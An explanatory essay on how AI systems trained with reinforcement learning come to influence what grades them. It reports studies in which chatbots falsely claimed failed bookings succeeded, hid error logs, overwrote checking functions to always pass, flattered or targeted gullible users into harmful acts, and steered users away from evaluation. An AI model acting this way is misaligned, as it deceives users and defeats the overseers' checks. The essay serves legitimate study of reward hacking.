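# Which feedback sources resist influence by the AI system they evaluate

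## How a trained system can influence what grades it

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, something assigns the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The system being trained is called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs. Developers apply reinforcement learning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after those models have learned to predict text. This training is much of what turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, writes programs or runs errands.

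The judgement behind the reward comes from a feedback source, which may be the users who talk to the system, independent raters whom the developer pays, an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs), an automated checker (a program that accepts or rejects an output by fixed rules) or a real-world outcome that becomes known later. The developer wants good work, but the algorithm trains the policy to raise the source's judgement of its work. The policy can sometimes do this without improving the work, and anything it does to that effect counts as influence.

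### From a judgement to a changed policy

Training needs scores for many outputs and people judge slowly, so developers rarely train directly on human judgements. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects people's preferences between alternative answers and trains another model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Third, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make the word fragments in high-scoring answers more probable.

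Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are linked in RLHF: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how much approval the reward model predicts. Only the prediction serves as the reward in training, and because the reward model learns to imitate people's judgments, it shares the weaknesses of those judgments. When an AI judge or a checker grades the answer, its verdict is usually the reward.

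Suppose that a policy works as a travel assistant, that the airline's booking system is down, and that the policy generates five replies to one request. Four replies report the error and earn a reward of 0, because customers dislike hearing it. One reply claims that the booking went through and earns 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, turns each reward *r* into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of its group:

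advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

The five rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The false claim's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each honest reply's is (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The algorithm makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so the next five replies will probably contain more false claims. Once all five falsely claim success, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group does nothing to make honest replies more likely again.

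The formula contains the reward but no record of why the reward was high, so a lie that scores 1 gets the same reinforcement as a real booking that scores 1. No step in this calculation involves a wish to deceive. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty checkers, also states that repeated reward feedback is enough for exploitation. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing the task that the reward stands for.

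Training can only reinforce a false claim that the policy already makes occasionally, and current models do make false claims. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents, meaning language models that call outside software, on tools that had failed. The agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, mostly when the tool's response did not indicate the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports confident fabrication in 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool. One false claim in five replies is therefore a reasonable guess for the rate at the start of training.

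Training can make such a habit much more common. Developers often add a penalty of strength β for straying from the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) restates the known result that, at the best trade-off between reward and penalty, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 0.2, for example, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. The false claim would then go from 20% of replies (odds of 1 to 4) to 97% (37 to 1).

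### One failed booking, five sources

All of this arithmetic is based on a false claim earning a reward of 1, which depends on who is judging.

A customer who books a flight through an AI assistant sees only the conversation. In the simulated environments that researchers use to test such assistants, only the agent that calls the booking software can see the result (*A Matter of TASTE*, 2026). The customer can't tell from the message "Your flight is booked" whether the booking succeeded, and, if pleased, gives a thumbs-up either way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated customers in this position, and it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

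A paid rater who sees only the transcript has no stake in the trip, and so doesn't share the customer's wishful thinking. The rater may also have more patience and written guidelines, and might notice that the message lacks a reservation number. But the rater has no additional evidence, and one who can't look up a reservation number rewards the policy for inventing one.

The AI judge in this example receives the tool log, which records every call and response, including the error, but it may not base its verdict on that error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the actual state of the system contradicts the claim. It found that AI judges gave weight to confident closing messages and treated longer, more complex sequences of actions as signs of success. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal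 apps, false success made up 75.8% of the failures of agents that explicitly announce completion. The logs did contain usable information, since a detector built on the sequence of software calls reached an AUROC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

When a program grades an assistant by querying the booking database, the assistant's wording doesn't affect the result. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which assistants serve simulated customers, includes the state of the database at the end of the conversation in its reward. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses airline tasks from τ-bench's successor, in which the final database must match an expected one exactly. Under such a check, a false claim of success earns no reward, but neither does an honest admission of failure. Someone must also specify the expected database in advance, which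 a benchmark designer can do but a real customer who wants "something cheap around Easter" has not done.

If an AI assistant falsely tells a traveller that a flight is booked, the traveller finds out at the airport that there is no seat. *RLHS* (2025) bases a training method on the difference between feedback given before and after the outcome. Immediate satisfaction depends on what the user expects to happen, so rewarding it encourages the assistant to inflate expectations. Feedback given after the outcome does not depend on that prediction, but in this example it arrives weeks later. It can also be hard to tell who is at fault, because airlines cancel flights too, and an assistant still in contact with the traveller can blame the airline.

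### Five routes of influence

Persuasion is the most familiar way to influence a grader. A confident tone, an invented confirmation number or a compliment on the user's choice of hotel may each raise a rating. In another of their simulations, Williams and colleagues found that training made a chatbot agree more with whatever political opinion the user's question revealed. Text that doesn't resemble rhetoric can also persuade an AI judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, cites judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

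A policy may instead control what the evaluator sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software by issuing commands. The installation fails in two runs. The error message stays in the log of the first run, but in the second the assistant redirects it to /dev/null, which discards it. A person reading the second log cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or left the machine untouched. If they think the machine was more likely left untouched, they prefer the run with the hidden error.

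Let *G* be the true value of a run and *G*_obs the value that the evaluator expects after seeing only part of it. RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest average *G*_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that, when observations follow deterministically from the state of the world, if this policy has a lower average *G* than the best policy, it must show "deceptive inflation" (looking better than it is), "overjustification" (giving up some true value to look good, as with needlessly wordy logs) or both. The gap disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and already knows exactly how the policy behaves, but they call this case unrealistic. They left out systems that tell the evaluator how their own actions turned out, as the booking assistant does, and in 2024 they treated such systems as more speculative.

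Some influence works over time by changing the evaluator's beliefs or mood. Williams and colleagues simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If users tried it, they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. Training led the chatbot to omit the drawbacks, which pushed more users into trying it. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup is unrealistic, but it shows a route where, unlike the others, the later ratings are sincere. Asking users to rate more carefully would change nothing, because they really are in a better mood.

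A policy that can alter the measuring apparatus can raise its score without influencing the evaluator's opinion. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, includes a number puzzle in which the model has access to the file that checks its answer and replaces the checking function with one that always passes. Similarly, an assistant with write access to the booking database could insert the row that the checker looks for without booking a ticket. In one training experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, a policy that could overwrite its evaluator ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts, and its rate of correct solutions was 1.2%.

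Lastly, a system can avoid a bad grade by avoiding evaluation. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, some of the chatbot's replies after a failed booking questioned whether the customer should travel in such weather, and others kept asking for details as though no attempt had been made. Coding agents can skip required verification steps. The rules against reward hacking in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) forbid this, along with cruder offences such as editing the tests.

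### Resistance and accuracy

Researchers can test experimentally how well a source resists this influence. The most important error is the false positive, a wrong output that the source accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of all wrong outputs that the source accepts. Researchers measure this rate on the policy's outputs before training, train the policy with the source as its reward, and then measure the rate again. A smaller rise means the source is more resistant. Wen and colleagues measured a rise from 41.0% to 65.1% among paid raters in one setting. A source is insulated if the policy has no workable way to change the source's judgement except by doing the task.

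A rater's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a misleading measure of its resistance to influence. Suppose the starting policy handles 1,000 booking requests. It makes 900 bookings and fails 100 times, admitting 80 of the failures and claiming success in the other 20. A rater who reads only the transcript and believes every claim will approve the 900 real bookings, reject the 80 admitted failures and wrongly approve the 20 false claims. This rater cannot detect a false claim, but it gets 980 of 1,000 verdicts right, or 98%, because the policy's claims are mostly true.

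If training raises the false claims from 20 to 97 in every 100 failures, as in the calculation above, the same rater, judging in the same way, is right 903 times in 1,000, and its false-positive rate rises from 20% to 97%. This can get worse because the system earns as much for claiming a booking it never attempted as for making one, so the reward gives it no reason to keep making the 900 real bookings.

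A program that queries the database over a bad connection, which reverses one verdict in ten at random, is only 90% accurate. But a failed booking has a 10% chance of approval whatever the assistant writes, so a false claim gains nothing over an admission, and the false-positive rate stays at 10%. This makes the program the better source to train against, despite its lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion across their 58 studies. They find that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final result when training time is limited, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger cause stagnation or collapse.

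A low false-positive rate at the start does not guarantee a good result either. If only one failure in 100 had begun with a false claim, the rater's starting rate would have been 1%, and by the same formula it would still have risen to 60%. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed a steeper rise in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker they had altered to accept wrong answers close enough to the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. They then halved the accepted range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer. This version made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it came out worse, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in the same direction.

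Li and colleagues held the starting rate fixed. They trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, wrong answers made up 2.5% of rewarded answers by the end. When all 64 problems shared the same one, the average was 16.0%, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. A mistake is easier to learn when it is rewarded on every problem rather than on just one.

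A grader that performs better on a fixed test can even be less resistant to influence. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to grade mathematical answers, and it beat the original model in both precision and recall on a fixed set of examples. They then used each grader to supply part of the reward for training a policy. With the tuned grader, the rewards diverged from the judgments of a stronger reference model after about 450 iterations, and the policy's best average score on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6, compared with 57.3 with the untuned grader.

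Resistance therefore has to be measured during training, and Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end. These rates depend on the policy as well as the source. In one experiment in the survey, Llama-3.1-8B hacked its reward little or not at all, even after exposure to examples of hacking, while two Qwen models started hacking theirs. A false-positive rate can also rise without any influence on the grader, if the policy stops making obvious mistakes and only subtle ones remain. This is a good reason to compare verdicts on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues do. The false-positive rate also doesn't capture avoidance. If an assistant talks the customer out of the trip, there is no wrong output for anyone to accept, so the rate doesn't change while more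 requests end without a grade. Those requests have to be counted separately.

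## A chatbot trained on simulated users' thumbs-up ratings

The booking assistant that learned to lie about failed reservations came from a larger experiment, in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots directly on ratings from users simulated by language models. Training on real users' ratings appeals to developers because the ratings are free and arrive continuously, and because a chatbot that pleases its users also keeps them. Meta, for example, has trained its assistant on users' heart reactions. How far the experiment's results carry over to real users depends on whether they rate in the same way as the simulated ones.

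### The training loop

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it. In most of them, a copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. These simulated users were bad at giving a thumbs-up only occasionally, as real users do, so Williams and colleagues ranked the conversations by rating, labelled the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. With the usual 160 conversations per environment, that gives ten of each. They trained the chatbot on the labelled conversations, had the new version talk to new simulated users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

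RLHF normally compares two answers to the same question, but a user who presses thumbs-up has usually seen only one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can learn from such single labels. Its name refers to two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO the reference comes from a frozen copy of the model. For each answer, let *r* be the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the copy, and let *z* be the average of *r* over the policy's own answers. Training tries to raise

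σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for an answer with a thumbs-up,

σ(β(*z* − *r*)) for an answer with a thumbs-down,

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β (0.1 in this experiment) sets its steepness. Liked answers become more probable than they were under the copy, and disliked answers less. Because the curve flattens at both ends, an answer that has already moved a long way gets little further push. Williams and colleagues got similar results, more slowly and less reliably, from a simpler method that only imitates the best-rated conversations, and they put the blame on the feedback rather than on KTO.

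The researchers trained chatbots in four settings. Before training, the model behaved well except in some conversations about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

In "therapy talk", users describe a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence, and the simulated users liked replies that supported it. One user was a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit who was considering selling medicines from her pharmacy. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. In "political questions", the chatbot agreed with its users fairly often from the start, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme of them. In the other two settings, "action advice" and "booking assistance", it omitted drawbacks and made false booking claims, as described above. A model trained only on action advice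 also lied consistently about bookings. The same kinds of harm emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful reply. That is plausible for bookings, because customers can't see the tool's error message, but not for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. "Gameable" users still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, while the others rewarded it for discouraging that behavior. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

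Suppose each user gives 1 point to a reply they like and 0 to any other. Among 100 users, two want encouragement and 98 want discouragement. A chatbot that discourages everybody scores 98 points, one that encourages everybody scores 2, and one that encourages only the two scores 100. Training removes encouragement from replies to the 98 because they give it 0 points, so the chatbot's good behaviour towards them is not a disguise for how it treats the other two.

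The policy has to tell the users apart to earn the last two points. Each therapy conversation began with the app's notes on the user, which listed age, job, history and character traits. The notes on a gameable user included a trait such as treating the therapist's words as absolute truth. A language model computes its reply from all the preceding text, so training could make it more encouraging when those phrases appeared. When asked whether a user should try methamphetamine, a model trained on a mixed population advised against it if the prompt contained no notes, but recommended it if two such traits were added.

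The policy can learn to target gameable users from a cue that has nothing to do with gullibility. In a variant with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the policy learned to target those who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes described gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another variant, the openings were identical, so the policy could tell users apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

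A cue that vague would probably not be enough if gameable users were rare. If a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, encouraging a user raises the expected rating only when that user is more likely than not to be gameable. At a base rate of 2%, the cue must be at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The 2% result depends on a cue that strong, which the notes in the main experiment supplied. A real chatbot with a memory of past conversations might have one too.

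Ordinary safety tests missed the change. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and one of toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and with 2% gameable users the differences disappeared. The sycophancy tests use prompts such as quiz questions and poems. None contains notes on a trusting patient, the kind of text that sets off the harmful replies, so a longer test of the same kind would miss them too. Auditing conversations with actual users works better, because about two in 100 would be harmful. But a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful conversations 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a harm score averaged over all users would barely change.

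The model's written reasoning gave little protection against harmful advice. Given a private scratchpad, a model trained with 10% gameable users almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes in one test, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, yet only one reply in 20 advised against it. The prompt for these tests pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, so its reasoning may not be typical.

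### Safety data and AI filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to continue the safety training while the chatbot learned from its users. They mixed examples into every round of training from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets of preferences for more helpful or harmless answers. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. Scores on public tests did improve, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the remedy had worked. The added examples probably reinforced good behaviour in contexts like their own, while the users' ratings kept rewarding harm in therapy conversations.

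The second remedy used an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. An outsider can easily see that a therapist should not praise theft, however happy the patient is. Williams and colleagues tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything scored above 2 removed. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and using the five-point scale together with the negative examples did not combine their advantages.

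In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that the judge had accepted. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the false claims of success, and the policy learned instead to talk customers out of booking. Although the judge could see the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, a remark about the weather in New York contains no false statement for it to catch. When the filter removes a conversation, the thumbs-up label goes to the best-rated one that remains, which is the one that pleases the user and still passes the judge. AI judges have other weaknesses too, but this filter failed partly because it checked for a narrower range of behavior than users could reward.

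### What real users reward

The ratings did change the chatbot's behaviour, since the same model behaved well under the same instructions before training. But Williams and colleagues arguably wrote the result into their users. They told the rating model that a gameable user with a spending problem would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In the booking setting, they told it that the user doesn't like errors, and the booking tool always failed. They also told the chatbot that users could not see error messages, which comes close to suggesting that it lie. The researchers claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not that they know how often it would. They did not train on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

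The simulations leave open whether real people give such ratings and whether training on real ratings has the same effect. There is little public evidence on the second question, though OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for flattering users after adding thumbs ratings to its reward. There is much more evidence on whether real people give such ratings.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a study of real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Readers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A chatbot that confirms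 a delusion has potential for "reality distortion". One that gives a verdict on whether a partner is abusive can distort value judgements, and one that writes out a user's private messages word for word can distort actions.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software development, at under 1%. Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief (0.048%) or regretting a message that the chatbot had drafted (0.018%). These last two figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report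 their regrets. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average, for all three kinds of distortion and across subject areas. The share was also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their values. This difference is partly a result of the method, because expressions of regret helped to identify the second group. Still, it fits the idea that a rating reflects harm only once the user has noticed it.

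This is real feedback from the kind of source that Williams and colleagues simulated, but it shows only a correlation. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who come for reassurance may just be generous raters. Only a minority of users leave ratings, and the make-up of that group is unknown.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model shows the same preference for disempowering replies. They took 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out such replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Their standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best of *N* replies, where a larger *N* means stronger selection. As *N* grew, disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common, so the model did not show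 the strong preference that the thumbs ratings suggest, but it did not select against these replies either. They did not test a reward model trained only on thumbs ratings, which might well do worse.

Experiments can supply the comparison that the thumbs data lack. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher. Both figures held for imagined and live conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they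 were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

However, more flattery does not always earn more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had been given different instructions. Each of 200 people discussed policy questions with one version. The two sycophantic versions satisfied people no more than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users a great deal. The version told to put accuracy first scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model. Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone, so tone may explain some of the lower rating. The accuracy-first version was the most accurate in a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers. Its final accuracy was 81.9%, against 59.6% for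 the unmodified model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), provides the best evidence against a general preference for flattery. The researchers distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with someone who is right. They had an AI grader assess the user's claim and the agreeableness of each answer in three collections of human preferences. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

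| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall gaps are small, and much of the preference is for agreement with claims that deserve agreement. But the large figure comes from the website's users, whose position is closest to that of someone pressing thumbs-up. Their gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8% to 16.3%, while the crowdworkers' gap shrank from 12.5% to 2.9%. The three collections differ in their questions and instructions as well as their judges, so the comparison cannot show that being the user explains the difference. HH-RLHF is also one of the collections that Williams and colleagues mixed in as safety data, and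 its mild preference for agreeable answers may have made it less effective for that purpose.

Some users clearly dislike being flattered. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports posts from ChatGPT users who no longer knew which of its answers to believe, and from others who credited its validation with helping their mental health. When raters are divided like this, training can teach a chatbot to be frank with the first group and flatter the second, as happened in the 2% experiment. A small average gap is therefore little reassurance. The risk depends on the share of users who reward harmful replies and whom the policy can recognise, which none of these studies measures. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. That is well below 2%, and a vulnerable user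 does not necessarily reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the share of gameable users shrank, but they tested it with users whose notes made them identifiable.

This kind of targeting requires information about the rater. When the rater is the user, the chatbot has a good deal of it, because the user has just described their job, marriage and worries. It normally has no information about a paid rater who reads the transcript later. Williams and colleagues therefore expect paid raters to be harder to game, since only tricks that work on raters in general can raise the ratings.

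## Meta's assistant trained on users' heart reactions

In 2025, a team at Meta described training the company's assistant, Meta AI, on the heart reactions that real users can attach to its replies. The team called the method reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF). Williams and colleagues had simulated their users, which left open whether training on real people's reactions also teaches a model to influence them. RLUF's live results bear on that question.

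### One heart in a thousand replies

Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of replies. The team chose hearts as a training signal partly because they correlated with users returning 8 to 14 days later, which suggests that they reflect more than momentary pleasure. But people who already like the assistant probably both react more and return more. If so, getting an extra heart from someone would not make them more likely to return.

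At that rate, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million replies. The team assembled a million conversations, 100,000 of them with a heart, and trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, the model distinguished replies with a heart from those without fairly well (an AUROC of 0.85).

A heart, like a thumbs-up, rates a single reply, so the reward model can't easily tell whether the reply prompted it or the user was already in a good mood. To estimate how much the lack of a second answer matters, the team took a public dataset of paired preferences, removed one answer from each pair and trained on the rest. Accuracy at ranking answers fell by only 3%. This suggests that losing the comparison does little harm, but the remaining labels still came from people who had weighed two answers, which someone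 tapping a heart has not done.

Most replies get no reaction. Under P[Love], a reply without a heart counts as a zero whether it solved the user's problem, bored them or annoyed them. The reward therefore goes up if a new habit of the assistant's delights one user in a thousand and irritates fifty.

### Three weightings

The team trained three versions of the assistant on a weighted sum of rewards:

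reward = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × P[Love]

The weight *w* was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" version and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one. The team then served the versions to different groups of users and counted hearts over a million prompts per group. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from fixed sets of test prompts, and a reward model produces the helpfulness score.

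| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version clearly earned more hearts, with a 95% confidence interval of 187 to 374 extra per million. The moderate version's interval is 7 to 187, so its true gain could be almost nothing. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many hearts.

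The team reports that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because reward model scores usually have no natural zero. If this model follows the standard design, in which the difference between two scores gives the odds that people prefer one answer to the other, helpfulness declined noticeably but did not collapse. People would prefer the baseline's answers in about 52% of comparisons with the moderate version and 56% with the aggressive one.

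### "Bye! Sending love!"

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The assistant also said goodbye more often, sometimes when the user wasn't ending the conversation. It learned to do this because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, since people tend to react when a pleasant conversation ends. One high-scoring reply to a greeting told the user how nice it had been to chat and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye on that turn and every following one.

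These farewells account for little of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more farewells per million replies than the baseline. If each was twice as likely as an average reply to earn a heart, they added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts per million replies. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. A warmer reply may well be better for someone who wants company, so this change is harder to judge than a misplaced goodbye.

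Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The team classed the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because it did not repeat its farewells. But an assistant often has to ask a question to find out what somebody needs, and a reader of single replies could easily miss that it was asking about half as many. The team had guarded against the best-known exploit, longer answers, by checking that P[Love] barely depended on length. Length did stay within 2% of the baseline, but the policy raised its score in other ways.

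P[Love] was also biased against valid refusals, presumably because few people send a heart to an assistant that has refused their request, even for good reasons. In the moderate version, safety violations rose by 1.4 points and refusals of harmless requests fell by 1.1, which fits this bias because both would happen if the assistant refused less often. In the aggressive version, violations stayed above the baseline, while refusals of harmless requests returned almost to it. Neither version became safer, though differences of about a point may be partly noise.

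### Accurate prediction of the wrong thing

P[Love] predicted hearts very well. For each of ten earlier versions of the assistant, the team compared P[Love]'s average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts when that version went live, and found a correlation of 0.95. The predictions stayed reasonably accurate after the team trained the assistant to raise its P[Love] score. The average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while live hearts rose by 10% and 28% respectively.

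RLHF often goes wrong when the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates and that people would reject. Here, of the three quantities that Wen and colleagues distinguish, predicted approval stayed close to actual approval, and any gap was between approval and good help. An assistant trained on a more accurate P[Love] would probably not have said goodbye five times to somebody typing gibberish, because few users would send a heart for that, but it would still have said every goodbye that users did reward. A reward model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that its feedback source resists influence.

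An increase in hearts doesn't show that the assistant became more helpful. The team found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Approval is a particularly doubtful guide in emotional conversations, where hearts rose most. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, ahead of invented facts, and that users typically sought out this validation and built on it. Such users might gladly send a heart. A rise in hearts therefore could not have revealed this kind of harm, though there is no evidence that Meta's heart-trained versions caused it.

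### The case for using hearts anyway

The team argues for using hearts because paid annotators follow written guidelines, and their judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about. This is a serious concern, because a user can tell whether a late-night conversation cheered them up and an annotator reading it can't. To address the risk of reward hacking, the team combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety and adjusted the weights until the worst behaviour disappeared.

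The figures only partly support this. The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but the helpfulness score fell each time the weight on hearts went up. With a weighted sum, a policy can lose some helpfulness and still score higher overall if it gains enough hearts, so a fixed weight doesn't guarantee a minimum level of helpfulness. The team considered some trade-off unavoidable with a fixed amount of training. For future work, it suggested a stronger restraint, pursuing hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This would allow the assistant to say goodbye to a user who is leaving but not to one who has just said hello.

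The two parts of the defence are also hard to reconcile. The helpfulness reward was presumably trained on annotators' judgments. If annotators represent users poorly, the fall in the helpfulness score may not be a real loss, but the score is also a poor safeguard against flattery. If the score is good enough to be a safeguard, its fall means that the assistant got worse. Settling this would require a measure independent of both the helpfulness score and the heart reactions, such as whether users got what they came for.

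The moderate version is the strongest case for training on heart reactions. It lost little helpfulness and did not repeat its goodbyes, but it gained only about 97 hearts per million prompts and gave 14 more violating answers per thousand on the safety tests.

### Later attempts

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a second test, in a deployed model, of whether other rewards can limit the effect of training on user reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the added thumbs ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

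Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI launched the model because of this result. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up will score better on that measure, so the trial could not independently check the reward.

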